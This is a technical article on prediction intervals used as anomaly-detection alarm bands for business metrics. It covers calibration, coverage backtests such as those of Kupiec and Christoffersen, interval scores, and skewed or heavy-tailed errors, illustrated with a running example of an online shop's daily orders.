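# Prediction intervals for business forecasts used in anomaly detection: calibration, coverage and the cost of false alarms

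## How a forecast becomes an alarm

Anomaly detection is the search for values in a data set that do not fit the rest. Businesses apply it to daily figures such as orders, revenue, sign-ups and active users, because an unexpected drop can be the first sign of a broken checkout page, a pricing mistake or a fault in the software that collects the data. One person can watch a handful of these series on a chart, but a company with thousands of them needs a rule for deciding which values somebody should look at.

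The simplest rule is a fixed limit, such as an alert whenever daily orders drop below 8,000. Fixed limits work badly for series that grow or follow a weekly cycle, because a count that is ordinary for a Sunday can be alarming for a Friday. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues, 2026) separates point anomalies, which stand out on their own, from contextual anomalies, which are odd only for the time they occur. To take context into account, a company can forecast each value from the history of the series, put a range around the forecast, and raise an alert when the actual value falls outside the range.

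A prediction interval, or band, is the range in which a future value should fall with a stated probability, such as 95%. That probability is the band's nominal level. In *Prediction Intervals*, Chatfield (1998) thought it regrettable that most companies did not regularly produce intervals for their internal forecasts.

### One day at an online shop

Suppose an online shop monitors its daily orders. On Monday night, its software uses the order history to forecast 10,000 orders for Tuesday. The horizon, meaning the number of steps ahead that the forecast reaches, is one day. Chatfield notes that errors grow with the horizon for nearly all methods, so a forecast for Saturday made the same night would usually need a wider prediction interval.

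To set the band, the software looks at how wrong earlier forecasts were. A forecast error is the actual value minus the forecast. Suppose the shop's one-day-ahead errors average zero, follow the normal distribution (the bell curve) and have a standard deviation (SD) of 400 orders, so that on about two days in three the count lands within 400 orders of the forecast. The usual formula for the band is then:

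forecast ± z × SD of the forecast errors

The multiplier z comes from the normal distribution and is 1.96 for a nominal level of 95% and 2.576 for 99%. The shop's 95% band is therefore 10,000 ± 784, or 9,216 to 10,784 orders, and its 99% band is 10,000 ± 1,030, or 8,970 to 11,030. Chatfield advises forecasters to check that the errors are close to normal, since they can be lopsided or have heavy tails, with more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce.

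A prediction interval is easily confused with a confidence interval, and using the wrong one here would cause many false alarms. A confidence interval is a range for a fixed but unknown quantity, such as the shop's true average number of orders. A prediction interval is a range for one future value, which varies by chance even if the forecaster knows the average exactly. If 100 past days average 10,000 orders with an SD of 400, the 95% confidence interval for the true average runs from about 9,922 to 10,078. Used as an alarm band, it would trigger an alert on about 84% of normal days.

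On Tuesday night the actual count comes in at 9,100 orders. A value outside the band is a breach, whatever its cause, and 9,100 breaches the 95% band but not the 99% band. The comparison is easy to program. *Detect anomalies outside the forecast*, a documentation page for the monitoring product Grafana, describes a metric that equals 1 when the actual value is above the band, −1 when it is below and 0 when it is inside.

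Snowflake, which sells a cloud database with a built-in anomaly detector, gives an example in its documentation using store sales. The software fits a model to past sales, compares new sales with the prediction interval, and sends an email if any value falls outside it. Bhatnagar, Kassianik and colleagues (2021) warn in *Merlion*, their paper on a Salesforce software library for forecasting and anomaly detection, that frequent false alerts tire the people who investigate them and may lead users to think the system unreliable. Many production systems therefore run further automatic checks before they alert anyone.

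The software adds Tuesday's count to the history, refits its model and repeats the process. Bhatnagar and colleagues imitate this in their tests by retraining at regular intervals, such as once a day, on the entire history or on a recent window of perhaps four weeks. A pretrained forecasting model doesn't need refitting, because its developers have already trained it on many other series. Google Cloud's *The AI.DETECT_ANOMALIES function* describes a detector that uses such a model, TimesFM, to calculate bounds for the latest sales from a table of past sales.

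Grafana warns that each retraining also recalculates the forecast metric for past days, so a chart drawn in June may no longer show the breach that triggered an alert in May. A company that wants to audit its alerts has to store each band as it stood at the time.

### Breaches, anomalies and p-values

Tuesday's count fell outside the band, but whether it was an anomaly depends on what caused it. No definition of an anomaly is broadly accepted, but one that Hawkins gave in 1980, which appears in *When lookout sees crackle* (2026), suits the shop. He described an anomaly as a value so far from the others that one suspects a different mechanism produced it. If the payment page failed for two hours on Tuesday, 9,100 was an anomaly. If nothing failed and fewer people happened to shop, the alert was a false alarm. The opposite mistake is a missed anomaly. For example, the payment page fails on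 a day that would have brought 10,600 orders, the count comes to 9,700, and no alert goes out.

The p-value puts a number on how unusual 9,100 would be for an ordinary day. It is the probability, if nothing is wrong, of a value at least as extreme as the one observed. For normal errors, Hyndman and Frazier (2026), in *Anomaly detection using surprisals*, write it as:

p = 2 × [1 − Φ(|y − μ| / σ)]

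Here y is the actual value, μ is the forecast, σ is the SD of the errors, and Φ(x) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and SD 1 is at most x. The factor of 2 makes the p-value two-sided, so a count above the forecast gets the same p-value as one equally far below it. On Tuesday the actual value is 900/400 = 2.25 SDs from the forecast, so p is 2.4%.

The two-sided p-value shrinks as the actual value moves away from the forecast, and it reaches 5% at 1.96 SDs, where the 95% band ends. The actual value therefore falls outside the 95% band exactly when the p-value is below 5%, and outside the 99% band exactly when the p-value is below 1%.

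| Actual orders | Forecast error | Error in SDs | Two-sided p-value | 95% band | 99% band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,300 | +300 | 0.75 | 45% | inside | inside |
| 9,400 | −600 | −1.50 | 13% | inside | inside |
| 9,100 | −900 | −2.25 | 2.4% | breach | inside |
| 8,900 | −1,100 | −2.75 | 0.6% | breach | breach |

For any smooth error distribution, not only the bell curve, a forecaster can take the two-sided p-value as twice the smaller tail probability. It is below 5% when the value lies outside the central 95% band, which must leave 2.5% of the probability beyond each end. Hyndman and Frazier prefer a p-value that measures how rare values like the observed one are, wherever they lie. For example, if a forecaster knows that tomorrow will bring either about 8,000 orders or, if a sale goes ahead, about 14,000, a count of 11,000 would be in the middle of the central band but would hardly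 ever occur.

Product documentation tends not to distinguish a breach from an anomaly. Grafana labels every breach "anomalous", and Google Cloud describes one output column as the probability that a value is an anomaly. In the Google product, one threshold sets both the flag and the width of the band, so the score should behave like one minus the p-value, and Tuesday's 9,100 would score about 97.6%. In a year without faults, about nine days would score at least as high. The score is therefore not the probability that something broke, which also depends on how often faults occur, and the band doesn't measure that.

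### Good bands and good alerts

Coverage is the share of actual values that fall inside the band. A band is calibrated when its coverage matches its nominal level, so a calibrated 95% band should contain the actual values for about 95 of every 100 normal days. To be useful, a band also needs to be sharp, which means narrow. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) give the rule in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* as "the sharper the better, subject to calibration".

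One of their simulated forecasters shows why, and the same reasoning applies to the shop. Suppose the expected number of orders varies around 10,000 with an SD of 400 because of weekdays and promotions, and chance adds errors with an SD of 400. A forecaster who accounts for weekdays and promotions needs a 95% band of ±784. One who ignores them and forecasts 10,000 every day has errors with an SD of 566 and needs ±1,109. Both bands are calibrated over the long run, but on a day when both forecasts are 10,000, a count of 9,000 falls outside only the narrower band.

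Detection probability is the chance that a real problem of a given size raises an alert. For example, a fault that removes 1,000 orders from a day with a forecast of 10,000 has a 71% chance of pushing the count below the 95% band. Precision is the share of alerts that point to a real problem. If 5 of 20 alerts point to real problems, precision is 25%. The false discovery rate is the expected share of alerts that are false, which would be 75% if the system always performed this way.

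### Three ways the series can change

The calculations so far assume that the future resembles the past. A series is non-stationary when its level, seasonal pattern or variability changes over time. The change can be gradual or abrupt, and Chatfield cites the 1973 oil crisis and the 1990 Gulf War as events that suddenly shifted many economic variables. Each type of change makes the shop's 95% band unreliable in a different way, even when there is no fault.

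A level shift moves the average. Suppose a listing on a large marketplace raises average daily orders to 10,800 while the forecast stays at 10,000. The upper limit of 10,784 is then just below the new average, so about 52% of normal days exceed it and trigger an alarm until the forecast catches up.

A changing seasonal pattern is harder to spot. Suppose the forecast is 10,000 for every day of the week, and a new app leads customers to move some of their shopping from Monday to Sunday. Sundays now average 10,600 and Mondays 9,400, with the weekly total unchanged. The chance of a breach rises from 5% to 32% on those two days and stays at 5% on the other five. Coverage over the whole week is still 87%, which doesn't show that the extra breaches fall on Sundays and Mondays.

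Variability can change while the average stays the same. If flash sales make orders more erratic and the SD rises to 600, about 19% of normal days fall outside the old band, some above it and some below. A fall in variability is easy to overlook because it causes no false alarms. With an SD of 250, the old band holds 99.8% of normal days, while a calibrated band would be only ±490. A fault that cuts 700 orders from an average day leaves the count at 9,300, which is inside the old band and raises no alarm.

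These changes also undermine the common assumption that data are exchangeable, meaning that any reordering of the days would be equally probable. Errors after a level shift centre on a different value, so they are not exchangeable with earlier errors. Conformal prediction sets the band from the ranked sizes of past errors without assuming their distribution, but its basic guarantee relies on exchangeability.

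### Normal days and abnormal days

A monitoring team needs its prediction intervals to be calibrated on normal days. Martinez Gil and colleagues define the false alarm rate over non-anomalous data only, and they compute p-values from past forecast errors that are "ideally non-anomalous". However, the shop uses its interval to find abnormal days, and nobody has labeled which of its past days were normal.

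Outliers in the training data can widen a prediction interval enough to hide later anomalies. In an example from Snowflake, a store sold between 2 and 10 jackets a day for 14 days, except for one day when it sold 30. A model trained on all 14 days forecast sales of 9 for a later day, with a 99% interval from about −3 to 21, so it treated actual sales of 20 as normal. After the user labelled the day with 30 sales as an anomaly, the forecast fell to 6 and the upper limit to about 12, and the model flagged the 20. Snowflake attributes the first result to the outlier and the very short history. It advises training on a typical period without outliers, or labelling the known ones. This advice is sound, but to follow it the user must already know which days were abnormal.

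Removing too many past days from the data makes the band too narrow. Suppose the shop has had no faults, but an analyst deletes every past day that fell outside the 95% band and estimates the SD again from the rest. The estimate drops from 400 to about 348. The new nominal 95% band covers only 91% of normal days, and a second round of cleaning would narrow it further.

On Tuesday night, the shop has a count of 9,100, which may be due to chance, a failed payment page or the start of a lasting drop in demand. If it was chance, the day should stay in the history. If the payment page failed, it should be removed, and if demand has dropped, the forecast needs to be lowered. The payment logs or the following week's orders may show which it was, but the software has to produce Wednesday's band before anyone has seen them.

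## How coverage is checked

The shop's count of 9,100 breached the 95% band on Tuesday, but one breach is almost no evidence about calibration. Even a perfectly calibrated 95% band is breached on about one day in 20. Coverage can only be measured over many forecasts, and a company that has just built a detector can run a backtest instead of waiting a year to collect them. The software goes back to a past date, forecasts the next value from the data available then, checks whether the actual value fell inside the band, and repeats this for later dates.

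### Replaying the past

Cho and Matteson (2026), in *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals*, used a typical design. They gave each forecasting model 256 consecutive observations, had it forecast the next 16 steps, then moved the starting point forward one step and repeated this until the end of the test period.

A backtest should score only data that the model has not seen. Suppose the shop fits a regression with ten coefficients to 56 days of orders, and the true noise has an SD of 400 orders. The coefficients partly fit the noise in those days, so the errors there have a typical size of about 363 orders. On new days the typical error is about 434 orders, because the coefficients are slightly wrong. A 95% band based on the 363 figure contains about 95% of the 56 days but only 90% of new ones.

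Information from the future can also leak in through a model's inputs. *t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026), a report on a pretrained forecasting model, defines a cutoff after which the model may use only what people know in advance. That includes the shop's planned promotions but not next week's actual weather, even though the weather is already in the database when the backtest runs. The developers of a pretrained model may also have trained it on the test data. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested five such models on six datasets and noted that two of the models had been trained on one of the datasets, a collection of daily shop sales.

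Coverage should be scored separately for each forecast horizon. Suppose the shop's errors have an SD of 400 one day ahead and 600 seven days ahead, and it uses ±784 for both. Coverage is 95% at one day and 81% at seven, but pooling them gives 88%, which is wrong for both. Pooling also makes the evidence look larger than it is. A year of daily forecasts, each reaching seven days ahead, produces 2,555 intervals but only about 365 actual values, and one unusual day can fall outside seven intervals.

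One way to avoid the overlap is to move the starting date by the full length of the forecast, as *Foundation models for time series forecasting* (2025) does. But if a shop with daily data forecasts seven days and then moves the start by seven days, its one-day-ahead forecasts always fall on the same weekday, so the effect of the horizon can't be separated from the effect of the weekday. Moving the start one day at a time and reporting each horizon separately avoids this.

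Some users need the whole week to stay inside the band. Sabashvili (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting*, uses "joint coverage" for the share of complete forecast paths that stay inside the band. Joint coverage is much lower than daily coverage. If breaches were independent, all seven days would fall inside their 95% bands in only about 70% of weeks.

### Counting breaches

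The standard tests come from banking. Banks forecast a "value-at-risk", a loss they should exceed on only, say, 1% of days, and regulators check how often the real losses were larger. This forecast is a one-sided prediction interval, and the same arithmetic works for two-sided intervals.

Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, proposed a test of the number of breaches. Let T be the number of days, x the number of breaches, p the breach rate that the band promises (1% for a 99% band) and π = x/T the rate in the data. The statistic is:

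LR = 2 × [x × ln(π/p) + (T − x) × ln((1 − π)/(1 − p))]

The likelihood-ratio statistic LR compares how probable the record of breaches would be at the observed breach rate π with how probable it would be at the promised rate p. LR is zero when the two rates are equal and grows as they move apart in either direction. If the band is correct and breaches are independent, LR approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, so it exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

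Suppose the shop's 99% band had 8 breaches in 365 days. The breach rate π is 2.19%, LR is 3.91 and the p-value is 4.8%, so the test narrowly rejects the band at the 5% level. With 7 breaches, LR is 2.45 and the band passes.

The formula runs into the logarithm of zero when there are no breaches, and a correct 99% band has a 2.6% chance of a year without any. Campbell (2005), in *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures*, a paper from the US Federal Reserve, suggests a simpler statistic for this case:

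z = (x − Tp) / √(Tp(1 − p))

For a large sample, z is approximately standard normal. A year with no breaches gives z = −1.92, just inside the usual limits of ±1.96.

### How little a year can show

A correct 99% band on daily data should average 3.65 breaches a year. Eight or more will occur in about 3% of years, so a company that rejects bands at eight breaches will rarely reject a correct one. However, a band with a true breach rate of 2%, which produces twice as many false alarms as intended, will reach eight breaches in only about 45% of years, so it will pass the annual check more often than not.

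The 95% band is much easier to test because it has more breaches to count:

| | 99% band | 95% band |
|---|---|---|
| Expected breaches in 365 days | 3.65 | 18.25 |
| Breaches that pass Kupiec's test | 1 to 7 | 11 to 26 |
| Measured coverage that passes | 98.1% to 99.7% | 92.9% to 97.0% |
| Chance of rejecting a band whose true breach rate is double | about 45% | about 96% |

A second year of backtest data only raises the chance of catching a doubled breach rate at the 99% level from 45% to about 60%. For a worse band, with a breach rate of 3% instead of 1%, Campbell reports Kupiec's figures as about 65% in one year of trading days and roughly 90% in two. (Campbell gives the threshold for the 65% figure as eight breaches, but 65% is the chance of seven or more, and the chance of eight or more is 50%.) A shop may also not want to test on two years of history, since its customers and prices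 may have been different in the older year.

Bank regulators allowed for the weak evidence by raising the penalty gradually. *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates* (Lopez, 1998) describes the US rules that took effect in 1998, which put a bank's 99% forecast in a green zone if it had four or fewer breaches in 250 trading days, a yellow zone if it had five to nine and a red zone if it had ten or more. The bank had to hold more capital as the count rose through the yellow zone. A correct forecast leaves the green zone about 11% of the time, and one with double the breach rate stays in it 44% of the time. Starting with a small penalty reduces the harm to a bank whose forecast is correct. A monitoring team could sensibly do something similar, reviewing the band after five breaches and rebuilding it after ten.

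Several levels can also be tested together. Pearson's Q test groups the days by how extreme they were, such as beyond the 99% limit, between the 95% and 99% limits, and inside both, and compares the number in each group with the number expected. In simulations of one year, Campbell found that it detected the worst of three faulty risk models 33% of the time, against 26% for Kupiec's test at the 1% level. The gain is modest, and the Q test can reject a model for errors in the middle of the distribution, which alarms don't use.

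A company with 100 daily metrics can pool a year of results, which gives 36,500 metric-days and 365 expected breaches at the 99% level. The breaches are far from independent, because one public holiday can push all 100 metrics outside their intervals on the same day, so the pooled sample gives less evidence about coverage than 36,500 independent observations would.

### Breaches that come in runs

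Kupiec's test would pass a 95% band that had no breaches for 49 weeks and then one every day for 18 days. Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating Interval Forecasts*, objected that most researchers tested only average coverage, even when the size of the errors clearly changed over time. If the band adjusts properly, a breach yesterday should not change the chance of a breach today.

Christoffersen's test of this sorts every pair of neighbouring days into four groups. Write n00 for the number of times a day inside the band followed another day inside it, n01 for a breach after a day inside, n10 for a day inside after a breach, and n11 for a breach after a breach. The breach rate after a day inside is π0 = n01/(n00 + n01), the rate after a breach is π1 = n11/(n10 + n11), and π is the rate over all pairs. The statistic, which *The Uncertain Shape of Grey Swans* (2020) gives in an equivalent form,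 is:

LR_ind = 2 × [n00 ln(1 − π0) + n01 ln π0 + n10 ln(1 − π1) + n11 ln π1 − (n00 + n10) ln(1 − π) − (n01 + n11) ln π]

The statistic is close to zero when π0 and π1 are equal, and its 5% limit is again 3.84. Adding Kupiec's LR to it gives a joint test of the count and clustering of misses, with two degrees of freedom and a 5% limit of 5.99.

Suppose the shop's 95% band had 18 breaches in a year, five of them on the day after another breach. The expected count is also about 18, so the band passes Kupiec's test (LR = 0.004). But the breach rate was 28% after a breach and 3.8% after a day inside the band. If breaches were independent, only about one would have followed another, so the band clearly fails the independence test (LR_ind = 11.2). A forecast that adjusts slowly to a level shift would produce this pattern.

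Passing these tests over one year is weak evidence that a band adjusts as its series changes, because the tests often miss milder clustering of breaches. Campbell gives the case of a 5% value-at-risk with a breach rate of 20% after a breach and 4.2% otherwise. The independence test detected the clustering 56% of the time. The joint test detected it 50% of the time, since it also checks the average breach rate, which is correct in this case. Lopez simulated 250-day samples in which the size of market movements changed over time, and tested a 1% value-at-risk taken from the ranked returns of the previous 500 days. Kupiec's test rejected it in 23% of samples and the joint test in 33%.

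The test compares only neighbouring days, and Campbell points out that it cannot detect a breach rate that depends on what happened a week ago, which is the more likely pattern for a shop. Pairing each day with the same weekday in the previous week and computing the same statistic solves this. The neighbouring-day test also tends to reject seven-day-ahead forecasts even when their bands are perfect, because forecasts made on successive nights share six days of surprises, so their errors are related.

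Clustering also makes the coverage figure less certain. *Conformal Coverage of Time Series* (2026) examined a 90% band for an hourly demand series and measured coverage of 91.2% over 8,760 hours. If breaches were independent, chance would move that figure by only about 0.3 percentage points, and a test that treated the data as exchangeable found a significant departure from 90%. A test of the same forecasts and bands that used blocks of consecutive hours, which preserved the dependence between hours, found no significant departure.

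Christoffersen's test treats runs of breaches as a fault in the band, whereas the block test allows for them and checks only whether long-run average coverage could still be 90%. The block test may be enough for an electricity planner who cares about the yearly average, but a team that receives an alert for each breach has to consider the runs.

### Averages that hide failures

Suppose the shop's band covers 97.5% of actual values on six days of the week and 80% on Sundays. The average is (6 × 97.5 + 80)/7 = 95%, which is the nominal level. In a year the shop gets about 10 false alarms on Sundays and 8 on all other days combined. On those other days the band is wider than it needs to be, so real faults are easier to miss. The band still passes Kupiec's test, because the total of about 18 breaches matches the number expected at 95% coverage.

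Coverage by weekday is the share of Mondays inside the band, the share of Tuesdays, and so on. The shop can also split coverage by horizon or by segment, such as country, sales channel, or days with and without a promotion. *pintervals* (2026), which describes a software package for prediction intervals, summarises the results as the average absolute gap between each group's coverage and the nominal level. For the shop, that is (6 × 2.5 + 15)/7, or 4.3 percentage points, even though its overall coverage equals the nominal level.

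The package's tests also split days by the size of the actual value, but those results are harder to interpret. If the shop groups its days by how many orders came in, the group with the fewest orders will contain most of the days that fell below the band, so its coverage will look low even when the band is well calibrated. Grouping by the forecast, or by anything else known the night before, avoids this.

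Checking coverage separately for each weekday leaves little data in each group. A year has only 52 Sundays, and a correct 95% band has a 4.5% chance of six or more breaches on them. The chance that at least one of the seven weekdays reaches six is 27%. Raising the threshold to eight breaches lowers the chance of wrongly doubting a correct band to 3% a year, and a weekday with true coverage of 80% still reaches eight 84% of the time. A year of data is therefore enough to find a failure of that size, but not a slight one.

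Averaging over many series in a benchmark can hide large differences in coverage. In *Foundation or Formula?* (2026), one model's 80% band had average coverage of 80.2% to 83.4%, depending on series length, but its coverage in individual scenarios ranged from 58.3% to 92.1%. Because large datasets dominate an average that weights every forecast equally, Meyer and colleagues also report one that weights every dataset equally.

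Rolling coverage is used to find periods when the band fails. It is the share of the most recent forecasts, perhaps the last 100, whose actual values fell inside the band, recalculated each day. After the level shift described earlier, 52% of normal days breached the 95% band. If the forecast needs 14 days to catch up and the band is correct for the rest of the year, annual coverage is about 93%, which passes Kupiec's test, but rolling coverage over 30 days falls to about 73%.

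Cho and Matteson summarize rolling coverage as the root-mean-square difference between the coverage in each 100-forecast window and the nominal level. This exposes bands whose coverage is fine on average but poor at times, such as an 80% band for daily bike rentals whose rolling coverage sometimes dropped below 60%. Even a perfect band doesn't score zero, because chance alone moves the coverage of 100 independent forecasts by about 4 points at the 80% level and 2.2 points at the 95% level. A score near those values is therefore as good as a band can get. A shorter window reacts faster but is noisier. Over 30 days, the chance variation at the 95% level is 4 points.

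Meyer and colleagues note that both limits of a band may be off in the same direction, with too many breaches on one side and too few on the other. Overall coverage can still be right. If 17 of the shop's 18 breaches fall below the band and one above, coverage is 95%, but the lower limit is too high and causes nearly twice as many low-side alarms as it should. Counting the breaches on each side separately shows this.

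### Scoring the width as well

Coverage takes no account of width. A forecaster who gives a band from zero to a million orders on 19 nights out of 20, and an absurdly narrow one on the twentieth, gets 95% coverage. The interval score, or Winkler score, which *conformalForecast* (2026) traces to Winkler's work in 1972, penalises both width and breaches. For a band from l to u with nominal level 1 − α, and an actual value y, the score is:

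- u − l, if y is inside the band
- (u − l) + (2/α) × (l − y), if y is below it
- (u − l) + (2/α) × (y − u), if y is above it

A lower interval score is better. For a 95% band, α is 0.05, so the score adds 40 points to the band's width for each order by which the actual value falls outside the band. Suppose the shop's 95% band is 9,216 to 10,784 and the actual value is 9,000. The band is 1,568 wide and the value is 216 below the lower limit, so the score is 1,568 + 40 × 216 = 10,208. If the value were inside the band, the score would be 1,568.

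The multiplier 2/α makes the correct limits the best ones to report. The shop's errors have an SD of 400, and a forecaster who considers other widths gets these averages over many normal days:

| Band | Coverage | Width | Average penalty | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±600 | 86.6% | 1,200 | 938 | 2,138 |
| ±784 | 95.0% | 1,568 | 302 | 1,870 |
| ±1,200 | 99.7% | 2,400 | 12 | 2,412 |

The pinball loss does the same job for one end of a band. Each end is a quantile: the lower limit of a 95% band is the 2.5% quantile, the value that orders should fall below on 2.5% of days. For a forecast quantile at level q, and with d the actual value minus that quantile, the loss is:

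- q × d, if d is zero or positive
- (1 − q) × (−d), if d is negative

The interval score is the sum of the pinball losses of the two limits, multiplied by 2/α. On the day with 9,000 orders, the lower limit is 216 too high, so its loss at the 2.5% level is 0.975 × 216 = 210.6. The upper limit is 1,784 above the actual value, so its loss at the 97.5% level is 0.025 × 1,784 = 44.6. The two losses add up to 255.2, and multiplying by 2/α = 40 gives 10,208 again.

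The interval score and the pinball loss both depend on the size of the series, so a company can't meaningfully average them over a metric in the thousands and another in the millions. The mean scaled interval score divides the average interval score by the typical error of a naive forecast, such as one that repeats the last value. The weighted quantile loss adds up the pinball loss over several quantiles and divides the sum by the total of the actual values.

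### Why the best score can go to a badly calibrated band

The interval score depends on the accuracy of the forecast as well as the width of the interval, so a more accurate forecaster can score better despite worse calibration. The two forecasters in the earlier comparison of sharpness have errors with SDs of 400 and 566. If the second uses its correct band of ±1,109, coverage is 95% and the average score is 2,645. If the first uses a band of ±600, coverage is only 86.6%, but the average score is 2,138, which is better because lower scores are better. With the first forecaster's band, the shop would have about 49 false alarms a year instead of 18.

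The score is still useful to the shop. Widening the first forecaster's band to ±784 repairs it and lowers its score to 1,870, while no change of width will bring the second forecaster's score below 2,645. But it would be a mistake to put the winning band into production without checking its coverage.

Adler and colleagues found that weighted quantile loss concealed a large difference in calibration between two models on a dataset of blood glucose readings. ARIMA, a classical statistical method, had the lowest loss at 56.26, about half a percent below the pretrained model TiRex at 56.56, but ARIMA's quantiles were badly calibrated and TiRex's were not. On this dataset the loss closely followed the accuracy of the central forecast, where ARIMA was second only to TiRex.

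The probabilistic calibration error measures calibration alone. It is the average absolute difference, over the nine quantiles from 10% to 90%, between the share of actual values at or below the forecast quantile and the nominal share. It lies between 0 and 0.5, and Adler and colleagues suggest that values under 0.05 are good and those above about 0.15 are poor. On the glucose data, it was 0.141 for ARIMA and 0.031 for TiRex. A companion measure keeps the sign of the differences, which shows whether bands are too narrow or too wide, but differences in opposite directions can cancel.

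A band can produce too many false alarms even when the calibration error is low. Suppose the shop's software estimates the SD of the errors as 306 when it is really 400, and so sets its 95% band at ±600. The calibration error over the nine quantiles is 0.042, comfortably in the good range, but 13.4% of normal days fall outside the band. The nine quantiles all lie in the middle 80% of the distribution, where a wrong SD has little effect, while alarms depend on the tails. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that the tails matter more for anomaly detection and propose testing quantiles as extreme as 0.1% and 99.9%. A company should measure the coverage of the exact band that triggers its alerts.

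### Real anomalies in the test data

All of these checks assume that the days in the backtest were normal. If 1% of the shop's days were anomalous and all of them breached, a band with correct 99% coverage on normal days would contain only 0.99 × 99% = 98.0% of all days. The breach rate would double, and Kupiec's test would reject the band about 44% of the time. Smaller faults lower measured coverage less. If each fault removes 1,000 orders from a day with a forecast of 10,000, only 47% of the faulty days breach the 99% band, and measured coverage is 98.5%.

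The effect on a 95% band is milder, since coverage drops only to about 94%. At higher nominal levels, real faults cause a larger share of the breaches. The monitoring team wants this, but it distorts the coverage test.

It would be a mistake to widen the band until it contains 99% of all days in the backtest, because some of those days are anomalous. If 0.5% of days are anomalous and all of them fall outside the band, it has to contain 99.5% of normal days to reach 99% overall, and the shop's limits move from ±1,030 to about ±1,122. If 1% are anomalous, it has to contain every normal day. A wider band misses some of the faults that the shop built it to catch.

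Outages in the test data also distort interval scores. If a payment failure leaves the shop with 6,000 orders, the count is 3,216 below the lower limit of the 95% band. This adds a penalty of 128,640 points and raises the year's average score by 352. The penalty for the ±1,200 band on the same day is 16,640 points smaller. Each large outage therefore biases the comparison toward bands that are too wide.

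Before computing coverage, it is best to remove days that an independent record, such as an incident log, shows were faulty. Removing days because they fell outside the band would guarantee good coverage for any band. The log will be incomplete, so some breaches will stay unexplained, and the business can report coverage as a range to allow for them. *Conformal Coverage of Time Series* did this for two missing hours, computing coverage once with both counted as inside the band and once with both counted as outside.

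Suppose a 99% band had eight breaches in a year, of which two were logged as faults, three were logged as ordinary days and three are unexplained. If the unexplained breaches fell on normal days, the band had six breaches in 363 normal days, and coverage was 98.3%. If they were faults, it had three in 360, and coverage was 99.2%. The raw coverage of 97.8%, which counts all eight breaches, fails Kupiec's test, but both adjusted figures pass.

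## Intervals as forecasting models give them

A coverage check can show that a band is wrong, but the cause is usually how the software produced it. Some software fits a model to the company's history and calculates the band from the model's errors. Other software feeds the history to a pretrained model, which outputs the limits of the band directly.

### Bands from a fitted model

Chatfield also uses the usual formula, forecast ± z × SD, for the band h days ahead, where SD is the standard deviation of the h-day-ahead errors. Fitting a model gives σ, the SD of its one-day-ahead errors, which is 400 orders for the shop. For longer horizons, the software has to derive the SD from σ in a way that depends on the model.

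The simplest case is a random walk, in which each day's value is the previous day's value plus a random change. The best forecast for any later day is today's value, so the error h days ahead is the sum of the h changes in between. If the changes are independent, their variances add up to hσ², so the error's SD is σ × √h. The shop's 95% band would be ±784 for tomorrow and ±784 × √7 = ±2,074 for a week ahead.

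Exponential smoothing allows the series to drift more slowly. It keeps a running estimate of the level and moves it each night by a fraction α of that day's error. If α is 0.2 and Tuesday's count is 900 below the forecast, the level falls by 180. A random shock on the target day therefore counts in full, but a shock on any day before it carries over only α times its size. Adding up the variances gives the formula in Chatfield:

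variance of the h-day-ahead error = [1 + (h − 1) × α²] × σ²

With α = 1, this is the random walk. The shop's 95% bands would be:

| Days ahead | α = 0.2 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 (random walk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±784 | ±784 | ±784 |
| 7 | ±873 | ±1,240 | ±2,074 |
| 28 | ±1,131 | ±2,183 | ±4,148 |

A shop that refits its model every night needs only the top row for its alarms. If it refits weekly, the alarm on the last day depends on an interval computed seven days earlier, and a wrong α matters a great deal.

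Chatfield accepts this formula only for a series without a trend or seasonal pattern, and only if one day's error does not help predict the next day's. Shops with a weekly cycle need a method such as Holt-Winters, which extends exponential smoothing with a growth rate and a seasonal effect for each weekday. In the version that multiplies the level by the seasonal effect, bands tend to be wider near a seasonal peak. The band for a busy Saturday can then be wider than the one for the quiet Tuesday after it, even though Tuesday is further ahead.

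### Simulated paths

Some models have no formula for their longer-range errors, but simulation works for any model that can generate data. The software takes its forecast for Tuesday, adds a random error, and treats the result as Tuesday's actual count when it forecasts Wednesday. It continues this way to the following Monday to produce one simulated path. After 10,000 paths, the software sorts the simulated values for each day, and the 250th lowest and 250th highest are the limits of the 95% band. Bands with high coverage need many paths. With 1,000 paths, only about five values lie beyond each limit of a 99% band, so the limits would vary noticeably from night to night.

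Paths are also useful for totals. If the shop's orders followed a random walk with σ = 400, the error in a seven-day total would have an SD of 4,733 orders, because a shock on the first day affects all seven. An analyst who treated the seven daily errors as independent would get 2,117, and a weekly alarm with a band based on that SD would go off far too often.

### Skewed and heavy-tailed errors

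The usual formula gives a symmetric band, which suits a large and stable series better than a small one. For example, a product line might have a median of 100 orders a day and errors proportional to its size, so that the logarithm of the daily count has normal errors with an SD of 0.5. The counts then have a mean of about 113 and an SD of about 60, and the formula gives a 95% band from −5 to 232. This band covers 95.4% of normal days, so it would pass a test of overall coverage. But counts can only breach it on the high side, so a day with no orders would not raise an alert. Snowflake's interval for jacket sales, which ran from −3 to 21, had the same defect.

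The remedy is to forecast the logarithm and convert the limits back. On the log scale the band is ±1.96 × 0.5 = ±0.98, and taking exponentials gives 38 to 266 orders. Exponentials keep values in the same order, so the limits stay correct and 2.5% of days still fall below the lower one. The centre of the band becomes the median instead of the mean. Zero has no logarithm, so products that sometimes sell nothing need a different transformation. The pretrained model t0, from Meyer and colleagues, uses the inverse hyperbolic sine, which is close to a straight line near zero and compresses large values much as a logarithm does.

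Heavy tails are harder to notice. Student's t distribution resembles the bell curve but has heavier tails, especially when its "degrees of freedom" are few. If the shop's errors followed it with four degrees of freedom and an SD of 400, the usual formula would give these results:

| Nominal level | Band | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | ±513 | 85.6% |
| 95% | ±784 | 95.0% |
| 99% | ±1,030 | 97.8% |

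With the correct standard deviation, the same formula gives an interval that is too wide at 80%, right at 95% and too narrow at 99%, where the shop would get twice as many false alarms as it planned for. Chatfield suggests replacing z with the matching value from the model's past errors or from a distribution with heavier tails than the normal.

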